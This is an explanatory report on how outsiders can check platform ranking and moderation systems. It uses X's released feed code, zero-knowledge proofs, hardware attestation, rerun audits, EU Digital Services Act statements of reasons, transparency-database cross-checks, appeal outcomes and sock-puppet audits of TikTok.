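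X released the code for its current "For You" feed in January 2026. A model called Phoenix, based on the company's language model Grok, predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to, share or report each candidate post. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the notes that accompany the code, gives the formula that turns these predictions into a score:

score = Σ *wᵢ* × *P*(action *i*)

Each *wᵢ* is a weighting that X chooses, and is separate from the weights inside the model. Blocks and reports have negative weightings.

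The January release omitted both the model's weights and the weightings, which set how much each predicted action counts towards a post's score. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both count as 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08. If a reply counts as 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.35, so B ranks first. Readers of the January code could not tell which post X would have ranked first. In 2023 the company had disclosed that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but Engadget reports that this time it withheld such figures "for security reasons".

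John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave a false sense that outsiders could use it to audit X. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, pointed out that nobody could run the system without the model. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, adds that earlier code showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. In the new system, any such preference would be in the trained model, where a reader of the code can't see it.

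Musk, who owns X, conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" but argued that people could at least watch the company improve it, and that no other social network allowed this.

#### What the May and August releases added

On 15 May X added a trained model that anyone can run. *Phoenix*, X's notes on the model, describes it as a "mini version" of the one that ranks real feeds. It has fewer layers and is a frozen copy from one moment, whereas X trains the production model continuously on new data. The package includes about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window and a sample user who has interacted with three of them. An outsider can change that user's history and see how the ranking changes, but can't reproduce anyone's actual feed. X's documents are also inconsistent about the small model's size. The main notes give it two layers and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent users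 and posts) of 256 numbers, while *Phoenix* gives it four layers and embeddings of 128.

A third release followed on 13 August. It included the weightings and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report. X also began testing a page that shows users any labels limiting the visibility of their posts. The company wants people to be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their ...", according to Social Media Today.

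The August code supports X's case better than the earlier releases did. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), Clayton Bax reports finding a filter for coordinated spam replies that skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also exempts replies from accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials. Outside testers would have struggled to discover those rules without the code. But X left out the prompts that set the criteria for the filter's language model, according to a comment in the code, to reduce "gameability".

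#### Whether X runs what it publishes

In July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system uses it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). By 25 July X had not named any reviewers or described a procedure, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”*). After the August release, Bax wrote that nobody outside X could confirm that the live system uses the published code without access to the production weights.

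Reviewers could do part of this check with hashes. They would build the program from the published code, using a process that always produces identical files, then hash the result and compare it with the hash of the program on X's servers. This takes little work once the build process is reliable, but the second hash has to come from machines that X controls, and X could install a different program the day after the review.

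Identical programs can also run with different settings. Bekavac and Mayer found a 0.75 factor in X's code, which X can override without changing the code. Platforms often adjust their weightings, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 release. A reviewer would therefore need to know the settings at the time of each decision.

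### Committing to a secret model

If the marketplace published its fraud classifier, fraudsters could adjust their listings until the score fell below 0.80. It can instead publish a commitment, which lets it prove later which classifier it had without revealing it now. To do this, it hashes the file of weights together with a secret salt and anchors the hash before version 7.3 makes any decisions. An auditor who later receives the file and the salt can confirm that the file is the one the marketplace committed to on that date.

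The marketplace must also state when each version is in force. Otherwise it could commit to twenty classifiers in advance and, after a complaint, pick whichever one gives a convenient score.

Continuous training makes it harder to prove which model made a decision. If a platform deployed a new version every hour, it would need 8,760 commitments a year. The commitments take up almost no space, but the platform would also have to keep the models. At 3 gigabytes each, roughly the size of X's small public package, a year's models would fill about 26 terabytes.

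A commitment fixes what version 7.3 is. It doesn't show that version 7.3 scored the camera.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced a particular score without revealing the model's weights. Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed this for Twitter (now X) in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (2023). Twitter had just released ranking code without the model's weights. Under the proposal, it would commit to the weights and then prove that the committed model had produced the scores used to rank a user's timeline.

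A toy version of the fraud classifier shows the steps. It has two inputs: *x*₁ is 1 if the account is new, and *x*₂ is 1 if the price is suspiciously low. The secret weights, in hundredths, are 50 and 40.

1. Engineers write the classifier as equations that use only addition and multiplication: *a* = *w*₁*x*₁, *b* = *w*₂*x*₂ and *s* = *a* + *b*. They convert decimals to whole numbers, and use tables for functions that don't fit this form.
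2. The marketplace commits to *w*₁ and *w*₂.
3. For the camera, both inputs are 1. The software computes *a* = 50, *b* = 40 and *s* = 90, which is a score of 0.90, and keeps all the intermediate values.
4. It produces a proof that some set of values satisfies every equation, and that the weights among them match the commitment.
5. The seller's software checks the proof using the commitment, the inputs and the score. It never receives the weights.

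A real model has millions or billions of such equations, and the checker tests them together. In many proof systems, the marketplace encodes its values as polynomials, arranged so that two expressions are identical if every equation holds and different if any equation fails. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so the checker compares the two expressions at one random point. With a degree of one million and about 10⁷⁶ possible points, the chance that a false calculation passes this comparison is below one in 10⁷⁰. The software usually derives the point from a hash of what the marketplace has already sent, so the marketplace can't pick a favourable one. The software also mixes random values into the polynomials to hide the weights.

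*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to training. In its protocol, ZkAudit, a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. The company can then answer an auditor's question about the data or model, such as whether the training set included a copyrighted work, and prove that the answer is correct. The protocol worked for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The company has to reveal the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its weights.

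#### Proving times

Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced a proof of under 200 kilobytes for a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (weights) in less than 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. *zkPyTorch* (2025), from the company Polyhedra, took 2.2 seconds per image for an image classifier and 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 200-token explanation of a removal would take more than eight hours to prove.

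The marketplace has enough computing time to prove its fraud classifier's decisions. At an assumed ten seconds per proof, its 1,000 daily removals would take one machine less than three hours. Feeds would need much more computation. If each score took one second to prove, the 1,700 candidates for a single refresh would take one machine 28 minutes, and 100 million refreshes a day would need almost two million machines running around the clock.

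A platform could limit its proofs to a sample of decisions. X's design would help because its Phoenix model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X could prove one post's score by itself. To prove that post's position in the feed, X would also have to prove the scores of the posts it was ranked against and the filtering that removed other posts.

#### What a checker still has to trust

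Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust that the equations describe the right model and that the proof software has no serious bugs. Some proof systems also begin with a setup procedure that produces secret values, and a participant who kept them could forge proofs. Rounding can also lead to different decisions, because the proof covers a whole-number version of the classifier, while the live one probably uses decimals. If the live version gives 0.801 and the whole-number version gives 0.799, only the live score crosses the threshold.

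The marketplace can also produce a proof long after the decision. Suppose an employee removed the camera listing by hand, and the marketplace ran version 7.3 on it only after the seller complained. The proof would correctly show that the committed classifier gives 0.90 for those inputs, although the classifier had no part in the removal. A log entry anchored on 14 May, with the score and a hash of the inputs, would make it harder to claim falsely afterwards that the classifier made the decision.

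### Hardware that signs what it runs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave or a confidential virtual machine, that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also produce signed evidence of what it loaded there, which is called remote attestation.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
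2. When the marketplace starts the classifier, the chip hashes the program it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The auditor sends a random number, so that the marketplace can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of a program that the auditor has inspected.

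To cover individual decisions, the program creates its own signing key inside the protected area, and the chip includes the matching public key in the attestation. The program then signs each score along with hashes of the inputs and the weights. This would also give reviewers of X's code a hash of the running program, which they would otherwise lack, without relying on X's word.

The method is fast enough for large models. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries. However, engineers have to adapt their systems, and the auditor needs access to the program, though not necessarily to the weights.

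The auditor has to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys safe and design its chips well. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the chips' protection. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or memory use. Others exploit bugs that the manufacturer has to patch, so an auditor must also check that the chip's internal software is up to date. Physical access is a particular concern for platforms because the company under audit often owns the building the machines are in. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from current server processors, and someone with such a key can sign a false measurement.

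The measurement also covers only what the chip hashed. If the classifier reads its threshold from an outside database after it starts, the marketplace can lower it from 0.80 to 0.70 without changing the measurement. An inspected program should therefore refuse outside settings or include them in what it signs. Each attestation describes one machine, so the marketplace could attest ten servers and send its real traffic to an eleventh, unless every decision must carry a signature from an attested program.

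### Rerunning a sample

An auditor with access to the model can check decisions by rerunning them, without special mathematics or chips. The marketplace commits to the weights and logs the inputs and score for each decision. After the log is anchored, the auditor picks a random sample of decisions, reruns them on a separate computer, and compares the new scores with the logged ones.

The odds of catching a substituted model by rerunning a random sample of decisions are much like those for sellers who check a removal log. If a model with noticeably different scores made 1% of the decisions, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Rerunning 300 decisions of a small classifier takes seconds. But sampling works poorly against rare interference. If the marketplace treated a seller differently in just one of 100,000 decisions, a sample of 300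 would have a 0.3% chance of including that decision, so a seller who complains should be able to have their own decision rerun.

The auditor sees the weights and users' data, so the marketplace has to trust the auditor with both, and the public has to trust the auditor's report.

#### Why honest reruns differ

Two honest runs on graphics processors (GPUs) can give slightly different numbers because computers round. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

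GPUs keep more digits, but they split each sum among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the GPU handles at once. The marketplace's server might score the camera alongside 63 other listings and get 0.9000001, while the auditor scores it alone and gets 0.9000003. The difference doesn't matter to the seller, but the two values have completely different hashes.

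A language model writes one token at a time, and if two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks. Everything after that token may then differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab describes sending one prompt to a large model 1,000 times, with settings that should always pick the most likely token, and getting 80 different answers. After he rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. Auditors could then compare outputs exactly, if they used the same software and type of chip. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

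#### Checks that allow for rounding

The alternative is to accept small differences. For a fraud classifier, an auditor could rerun decisions on several types of GPU, find that scores from the declared model and code never differ by more than 0.00001, and investigate any difference above 0.0001. Scores within 0.0001 of the classifier's decision threshold need separate treatment, since legitimate reruns could fall on either side of it.

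Auditors need more than a language model's output text to check which model produced it. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. The company running the model saves a compact encoding of the 128 largest values from the last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Rounding changes these large values relatively little. An auditor then runs the finished text through the model and checks that the largest values are nearly the same. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the encoding was made and checked on different GPUs.

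*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) can work from the output text alone. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the auditor knows the seed, a trusted copy of the model should pick nearly the same tokens, and the auditor measures how far the company's output departs from the copy's choices. The paper tests this on models with weights cut to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the 4-bit model's output departed further than the full model's in more than 99.9% of random pairs. A second version, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens.

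Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. A company that knows the limits could look for a model that stays within them, such as one with slightly altered weights that behaves differently only on rare inputs. The published tests mostly concern cheaper or faulty versions of a model, so they are weaker evidence of whether a check would catch a platform that changes its ranking for a handful of accounts.

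### What the marketplace would have proved

Suppose the seller receives a valid proof that version 7.3, with the committed weights, gives 0.90 for the camera's inputs, but one of those inputs, the €600 market price, is for a newer camera model. The proof is still valid because it doesn't check the price, and a rerun with the same inputs would repeat the error. To challenge the €600 figure, the seller needs evidence about camera prices.

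The proof also does not show that the classifier is fair. The classifier may penalize new accounts so heavily that it removes many honest listings, and each removal would still have a valid proof. To check for this, an auditor would have to examine the classifier's decisions across many sellers.

The proof also does little to show whether the stated reason is accurate. If the notice gave the photographs as the reason, the seller could see from the proof's list of inputs that the model didn't use them. But if the notice mentions only the low price, the seller can't tell from the proof that the age of the account also contributed to the score. The marketplace could rerun the model with changed inputs and prove those results too, but if it chose the changes itself, it could leave out the revealing ones.

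## Statements of reasons for moderation decisions and how they are checked

To find out which of the marketplace's rules the listing broke, the seller has to read the statement of reasons, the notice EU law requires a platform to give a user whose content or account it restricts. A proof that version 7.3 gave the camera 0.90 doesn't identify the rule. Researchers can compare a platform's statements with its other published figures, and users can test a statement by appealing against the decision.

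### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies when a platform removes, blocks or demotes content, cuts off payments, or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. By the day the restriction starts, the platform must tell the user what the restriction is, where it applies and how long it lasts. It must also state the facts and the law or term it relied on, any use of automated means, and how to appeal.

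The statement has to be specific enough for the user to contest the decision, but the article doesn't define how specific that is for a classifier. The marketplace has to disclose that software made the decision, but it is unclear whether it must also disclose that the account's age and the price produced nearly all of the fraud score. The seller could argue that the age and price were the "facts and circumstances" behind the removal, and the marketplace could reply that the relevant fact was the high score.

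Platforms don't have to send a statement to senders of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. A seller listing one camera doesn't fall under this exception. Ordinary ranking also falls outside the article. The seller should receive a statement if the marketplace moved the camera to the fortieth page of results as a penalty, but not if it appeared there because the ranking model predicted that few buyers would click on it.

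### The camera's statement, field by field

Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The fields of that database are in the European Commission's *API and Schema*. A marketplace that used the same fields for its notice to the seller might send this:

| Field | The camera's statement | Does the database require it? |
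|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Yes |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Yes |
| Term relied on | Listing policy of 1 April 2026, ban on fraudulent listings | Yes |
| Explanation | "Listings that appear fraudulent are not allowed" | Yes |
| Facts and circumstances | "We found signs of fraud in this listing" | Yes |
| Type of content | Product | Yes |
| Category | Scams and/or fraud | Yes |
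| Keyword | Inauthentic listings | No |
| Territory | All EU countries | Yes |
| Dates | Posted and removed on 14 May 2026 | Yes |
| Source | The platform's own initiative | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Yes |
| Ways to appeal | Internal complaint, dispute body or court | No, only the seller's copy has them |
| Score (0.90) | Left out | No field |
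| Threshold (0.80) | Left out | No field |
| Model version (7.3) | Left out | No field |
| Evidence (account age, price, market price) | Left out | No separate field |

The facts field holds up to 5,000 characters, enough for the marketplace to write that the account was four days old and the price was a quarter of the usual €600. The seller could then point out that €600 is the price of a newer model. But the database also accepts a sentence about "signs of fraud", which gives the seller nothing specific to dispute. The statement also gives dates but not times, so no one can tell from it whether the marketplace removed the camera before or after a rule change on the same day.

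### What the public can see

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database doesn't contain the content that platforms restricted. A member of the public could learn that the marketplace had removed a product for fraud on 14 May, but couldn't see the listing to judge whether it was fraudulent. Researchers can apply for access to the underlying content under Article 40 of the Act, but they have faced substantial obstacles.

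The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page reports 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, and puts the share of fully automated decisions at 43%. According to the FAQ, statements remain searchable for six months, and daily files can be downloaded for 18 months before being archived. The European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* instead gives five years for downloads, so it is safer for anyone who expects to need old files to save them.

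The Commission publishes a hash with each file so that users can check that it downloaded correctly. The hash function, SHA-1, is a poor choice against deliberate tampering, because since 2017 cryptographers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

### Comparing 630 million statements with the platforms' reports

The largest platforms also publish transparency reports, whose moderation totals should agree with the individual statements in the database. Studies of the database from 2023 and 2024 found vague grounds, empty optional fields and contradictions about automation. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), one of these studies, compared statements with reports by hand because each platform used its own report format. From July 2025, the Commission introduced common, machine-readable templates for the reports.

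*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) uses a program to compare two sources, which the new templates make possible. The sources are all 630.27 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and the platforms' reports for the same period. The table shows own-initiative actions, which a platform takes under its own terms without a notice from anyone else. The last column gives recall, the share of rule-breaking items that a platform says its automated systems catch.

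| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the reports (millions) | Reports ÷ statements | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.93 | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.05 | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 | 87% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.09 | 93% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 | 95% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 | 94% |
| X | None | 20.87 | – | 99% |
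| YouTube, apart from adverts | 0.17 | 29.95 | About 180 | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 | 48.25 | 0.99 | 99.96% |

For adverts, the number of actions YouTube reported and the number of statements it submitted agree to within 2%, so the company can evidently submit statements in bulk. For other content, it reported 29.95 million actions but submitted 0.17 million statements, or about one for every 180 actions.

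The platforms' figures for actions that began with a notice also differ between the database and their own reports. Snapchat attributed 1,755,538 actions to notices of illegal content under Article 16 of the Act in its statements, but 2,961 in its report. It may have labelled some of its own-initiative actions in the database as responses to notices. Even if it mislabelled all 1.76 million, more than 17 million of the own-initiative actions in its report would still have no statement. YouTube reported 84 actions that began with notices from trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices get priority, but submitted one statement for such actions.

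#### Automation and delays

X submitted only about 220,000 statements in the six months, all about illegal content. It marked almost all of them as concerning synthetic media (media generated or altered by AI). It also marked nearly all the decisions as non-automated, although most took effect on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call that combination implausible.

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. This mismatch may be partly due to labelling, because Facebook's statements came fairly close to its report when the researchers counted partly and fully automated decisions together. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube still showed very large differences. For example, Pinterest marked 99% of its statements as cases that people detected and software partly decided, but it reported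 that most of its own-initiative actions were solely automated. YouTube's statements matched its report on the number of actions against adverts, but not on the share that were automated.

The Act requires platforms to send statements to the database "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent theirs on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days of the half-year. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, then worked through the backlog over the following months. During such a gap, no one can use the database to detect a change to a stated reason.

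#### What the recall figures mean

Facebook reported a recall of 52% and an accuracy of 100%, which is possible if the accuracy was rounded. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. A classifier with 52% recall catches 520 of them and misses 480. Facebook also reported a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the posts the classifier flags do break the rules, so it would also flag about 22 posts that don't. It would therefore be wrong about 502 posts in a million, giving an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

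By the same arithmetic, YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software catches about one or two of every 1,000 violations. That is hard to believe, given that YouTube reports almost 30 million own-initiative actions. It may have measured something other than what the template requires. The high figures also need caution, since a company can only calculate recall if it knows which violations its software missed, for example from a staff review of a random sample.

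Under the templates, platforms should report these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, because a classifier can work well in English but badly in Slovak. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

#### How the platforms explain the differences

Several platforms explained their choice of legal ground. LinkedIn and Pinterest said they report content that breaks both the law and their rules as a breach of their rules. Snapchat and TikTok said all their own-initiative actions are based on their terms, although TikTok also submitted more than a hundred own-initiative statements that cited illegality. X said it takes no own-initiative measures on the basis of illegality. That doesn't explain why X has no statements for the 20.87 million actions it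 took under its terms, because Article 17 covers those too.

Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used countries as a stand-in for language. Google, which owns YouTube, complained that the Commission gives no precise guidance on counting users. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about 2 million foreign tourists a month. Google suggested it may have counted people more than once because privacy limits prevent it from tracking them across devices, but the figures were for signed-in users.

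The study gives no explanation from YouTube for its missing statements. The exception for spam could account for some of them, if YouTube counts spam removals in its report. Comments could be another cause. The *Transparency Report* of Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes between users and platforms, says that YouTube considers comments to be outside the Digital Services Act. There would be a gap of this kind if YouTube counted removed comments in its own report but submitted no statements for them, though nobody has shown that it does this.

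Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems produce the two sets of figures, particularly at X. They rated the quality of each platform's data from 1 to 5, and X received 1.00 for its statements and 4.67 for its reports. The ratings involve judgement and can hide serious problems. For example, YouTube's statements got 4 out of 5 for consistency despite the gap of 180 to 1.

#### What a cross-check can and cannot find

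These cross-checks take little effort and cover hundreds of millions of decisions, including those that no user complains about. They can reveal contradictions, missing periods and impossible values. If two totals differ, at least one is wrong or the platform counted different things, but the comparison alone doesn't show which.

Agreement between the statements and the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the platform writes both. Totals can also match by accident when missing statements in one category offset duplicates in another.

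A cross-check also can't establish whether a removal was right, because it doesn't involve looking at the content. Suppose the marketplace falsely told the seller that the photographs were stolen and sent the same reason to the database. The removal would add one to both the count of statements and the total in the report, and every check would pass. A platform that wrongly removed a million posts would also pass the database's checks if it filed a complete statement on time for each one.

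Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of automation, more mandatory fields, and automatic validation of reports before publication. They also suggest hashing the submitted files. Validation would catch a country code in a language field, but it would miss YouTube's mismatch, which someone could find only by comparing its records with the actions its systems had carried out.

### Appeals as a test of the stated reason

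Unlike a cross-check, an appeal involves somebody looking at the content. Article 20 of the Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and platforms can't use software alone to decide complaints. People who reported content that the platform then left up can also complain. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

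One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, so the camera's seller would need a different one. Its staff ask the platform for the content and decide whether the platform followed its own policies. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The staff read the post behind the suspension and found that it didn't support TikTok's stated reason, because it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok carried out the decision to restore the post and remove the strike against the account.

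The test works less well when a decision is upheld. If a reviewer agreed that the €150 camera looked like a fraud, the removal would stand even if the marketplace's statement had cited the photographs as the reason. An upheld decision therefore means that the content broke the platform's rules, but not necessarily that the platform gave its real reason.

#### How often platforms lose

Appeals Centre Europe reports more than 24,000 disputes for April 2025 to March 2026, about half of them eligible for review. An overturned decision is one where the Centre disagreed with the platform.

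| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left content up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% |

The rates vary widely by subject. Staff disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases where it had left up alleged hate speech, but in only 31% of those about alleged misinformation. For content that platforms had removed as fraud or scams, the category closest to the camera's, the rate was 58%. That figure comes from 33 cases, so chance could have moved it by more than 15 percentage points either way.

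These rates don't measure how often platforms' decisions are wrong overall, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 1,000 of those removals are wrong. If users appeal 59 of the wrong removals and 41 of the correct ones, the platform will lose 59% of the appeals even though only 1% of its removals were wrong.

A few organisations also strongly influence the figures. Three groups that campaign against hatred and other online harms submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which staff reviewed content that platforms had left up. The platforms lost 68% of these. The Slovak group digiQ, whose disputes mostly concerned posts in Slovak, won 84% of its reviewed cases. According to the report, most of those posts had got past the platforms' automated filters or had never been assessed at all. Recall figures for each language could reveal such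 failures, if platforms measured them well.

#### Decisions without the content

Appeals Centre Europe made 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions (72%) without seeing the content. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the body may issue a default decision in the user's favour. If the content is still online, staff can often view it through the user's link. They can't do this when the platform has removed the post or suspended the account, so suspensions are underrepresented among the reviewed cases.

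A default decision doesn't show whether the platform was right. Counting these decisions as defeats would raise the platforms' loss rate from 59% to 88%. If staff had been able to review all 10,285 cases, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 17% to 88%. For instance, platforms might hand over content more readily when they expect to win, which would make their loss rate lower in the reviewed cases than in the rest.

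Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. In those cases, an independent body may be willing to check a statement of reasons that cites a specific rule, but have no evidence to examine.

A favourable decision may also have no effect. The body told the platforms of more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. It still doesn't receive consistent data on what happens after its other decisions.

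#### The case against Meta's appeals

In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals process on Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If so, users couldn't tell Meta what was wrong with its stated reason for a decision.

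The case ended with commitments from Meta and no formal finding that it had broken the law. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made the commitments legally binding and gave Meta four months to implement them, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box to its appeal forms and let users attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). It will also make the tool for reporting illegal content accessible within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive adverts and the visibility of political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

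By the end of March 2027, a seller whose camera listing Facebook has removed should be able to attach three adverts for the same model at around €200. But the seller would only think to do this if the statement of reasons mentioned the price.

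## Testing feeds and their "Why this video" notices with automated accounts

A user whose feed fills up with gambling videos has no statement of reasons to dispute, because platforms don't have to give one for ordinary ranking. Outsiders can still study the feed with automated accounts, also called sock puppets, which are test accounts that a program operates to observe a platform. They can also use these accounts to check the short notices that explain why a video or advert appeared.

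### How an audit of a feed works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video app shows more gambling content to 18-year-olds than to 40-year-olds.

1. The auditor creates two groups of new accounts that differ only in their date of birth.
2. A script makes every account behave the same way, for example by watching football videos to the end and skipping everything else.
3. The program records which videos the app shows each account, and in what order.
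4. A person or an AI model labels each video as gambling or not.
5. The auditor compares the share of gambling videos in the two groups.

Both groups have to run at the same time. If the older group ran a day later, after a big match, the auditor might mistake the effect of the match for an effect of age.

Feeds also vary by chance. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran two TikTok accounts with identical behaviour and found only 10% similarity between the hashtags in their feeds. An auditor who ran only one account of each age couldn't tell whether a difference came from the date of birth or from chance.

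### Cloning an account to ask "what if"

Testing a control such as TikTok's "Not Interested" button is harder, because researchers must first give the accounts an interest for the button to undo. If they do this separately for two accounts, the accounts will have seen different videos by the time the test begins. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by copying one account's history into several others.

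The TikTok app reports to the company's servers which videos an account has watched. The researchers recorded these reports, rewrote them as if they came from a new account, and sent them to TikTok. The new account then had the same watch history without having watched anything. To test this method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and fetched the next 200 videos for each. The clones' share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and far higher than the share for three accounts with no history.

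The main experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. In the first, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its feed and skipped the rest. Cooking and sports betting soon each made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts that watched them, and fitness made up 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and each of the other topics made up 1.5%.

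In the second phase, the researchers made four clones of the account. Two skipped every video, and two pressed "Not Interested" on each video about the topic. In the third phase, one account from each pair continued as before, and the other went back to watching videos about the topic. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that went back got significantly more of these videos than the one that continued as before. They ran the whole experiment five times per topic.

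| Topic | Runs in which the button worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In the remaining runs, pressing the button and skipping videos worked about equally well. In a separate test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button.

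The button may work better than these figures suggest. The accounts watched each video before pressing the button, so TikTok received a sign of interest along with the complaint. The relapses also need careful reading, because the accounts had both stopped pressing the button and gone back to watching every video they found on the topic. Many users would want a feed to respond to this renewed interest.

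Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, argues in Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) that a button that doesn't do what the platform promises is a deceptive design and breaks the Digital Services Act. TikTok had not replied to the outlet's request for comment. To apply this argument to the relapses, a regulator would have to decide how long one press of the button should outweigh what the user watches afterwards.

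### How many videos and accounts an audit needs

Suppose gambling makes up 5% of the videos that the app shows to 40-year-olds and 7% of those it shows to 18-year-olds. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (95% confidence) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). The standard formula then gives the number of videos needed in each group:

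*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

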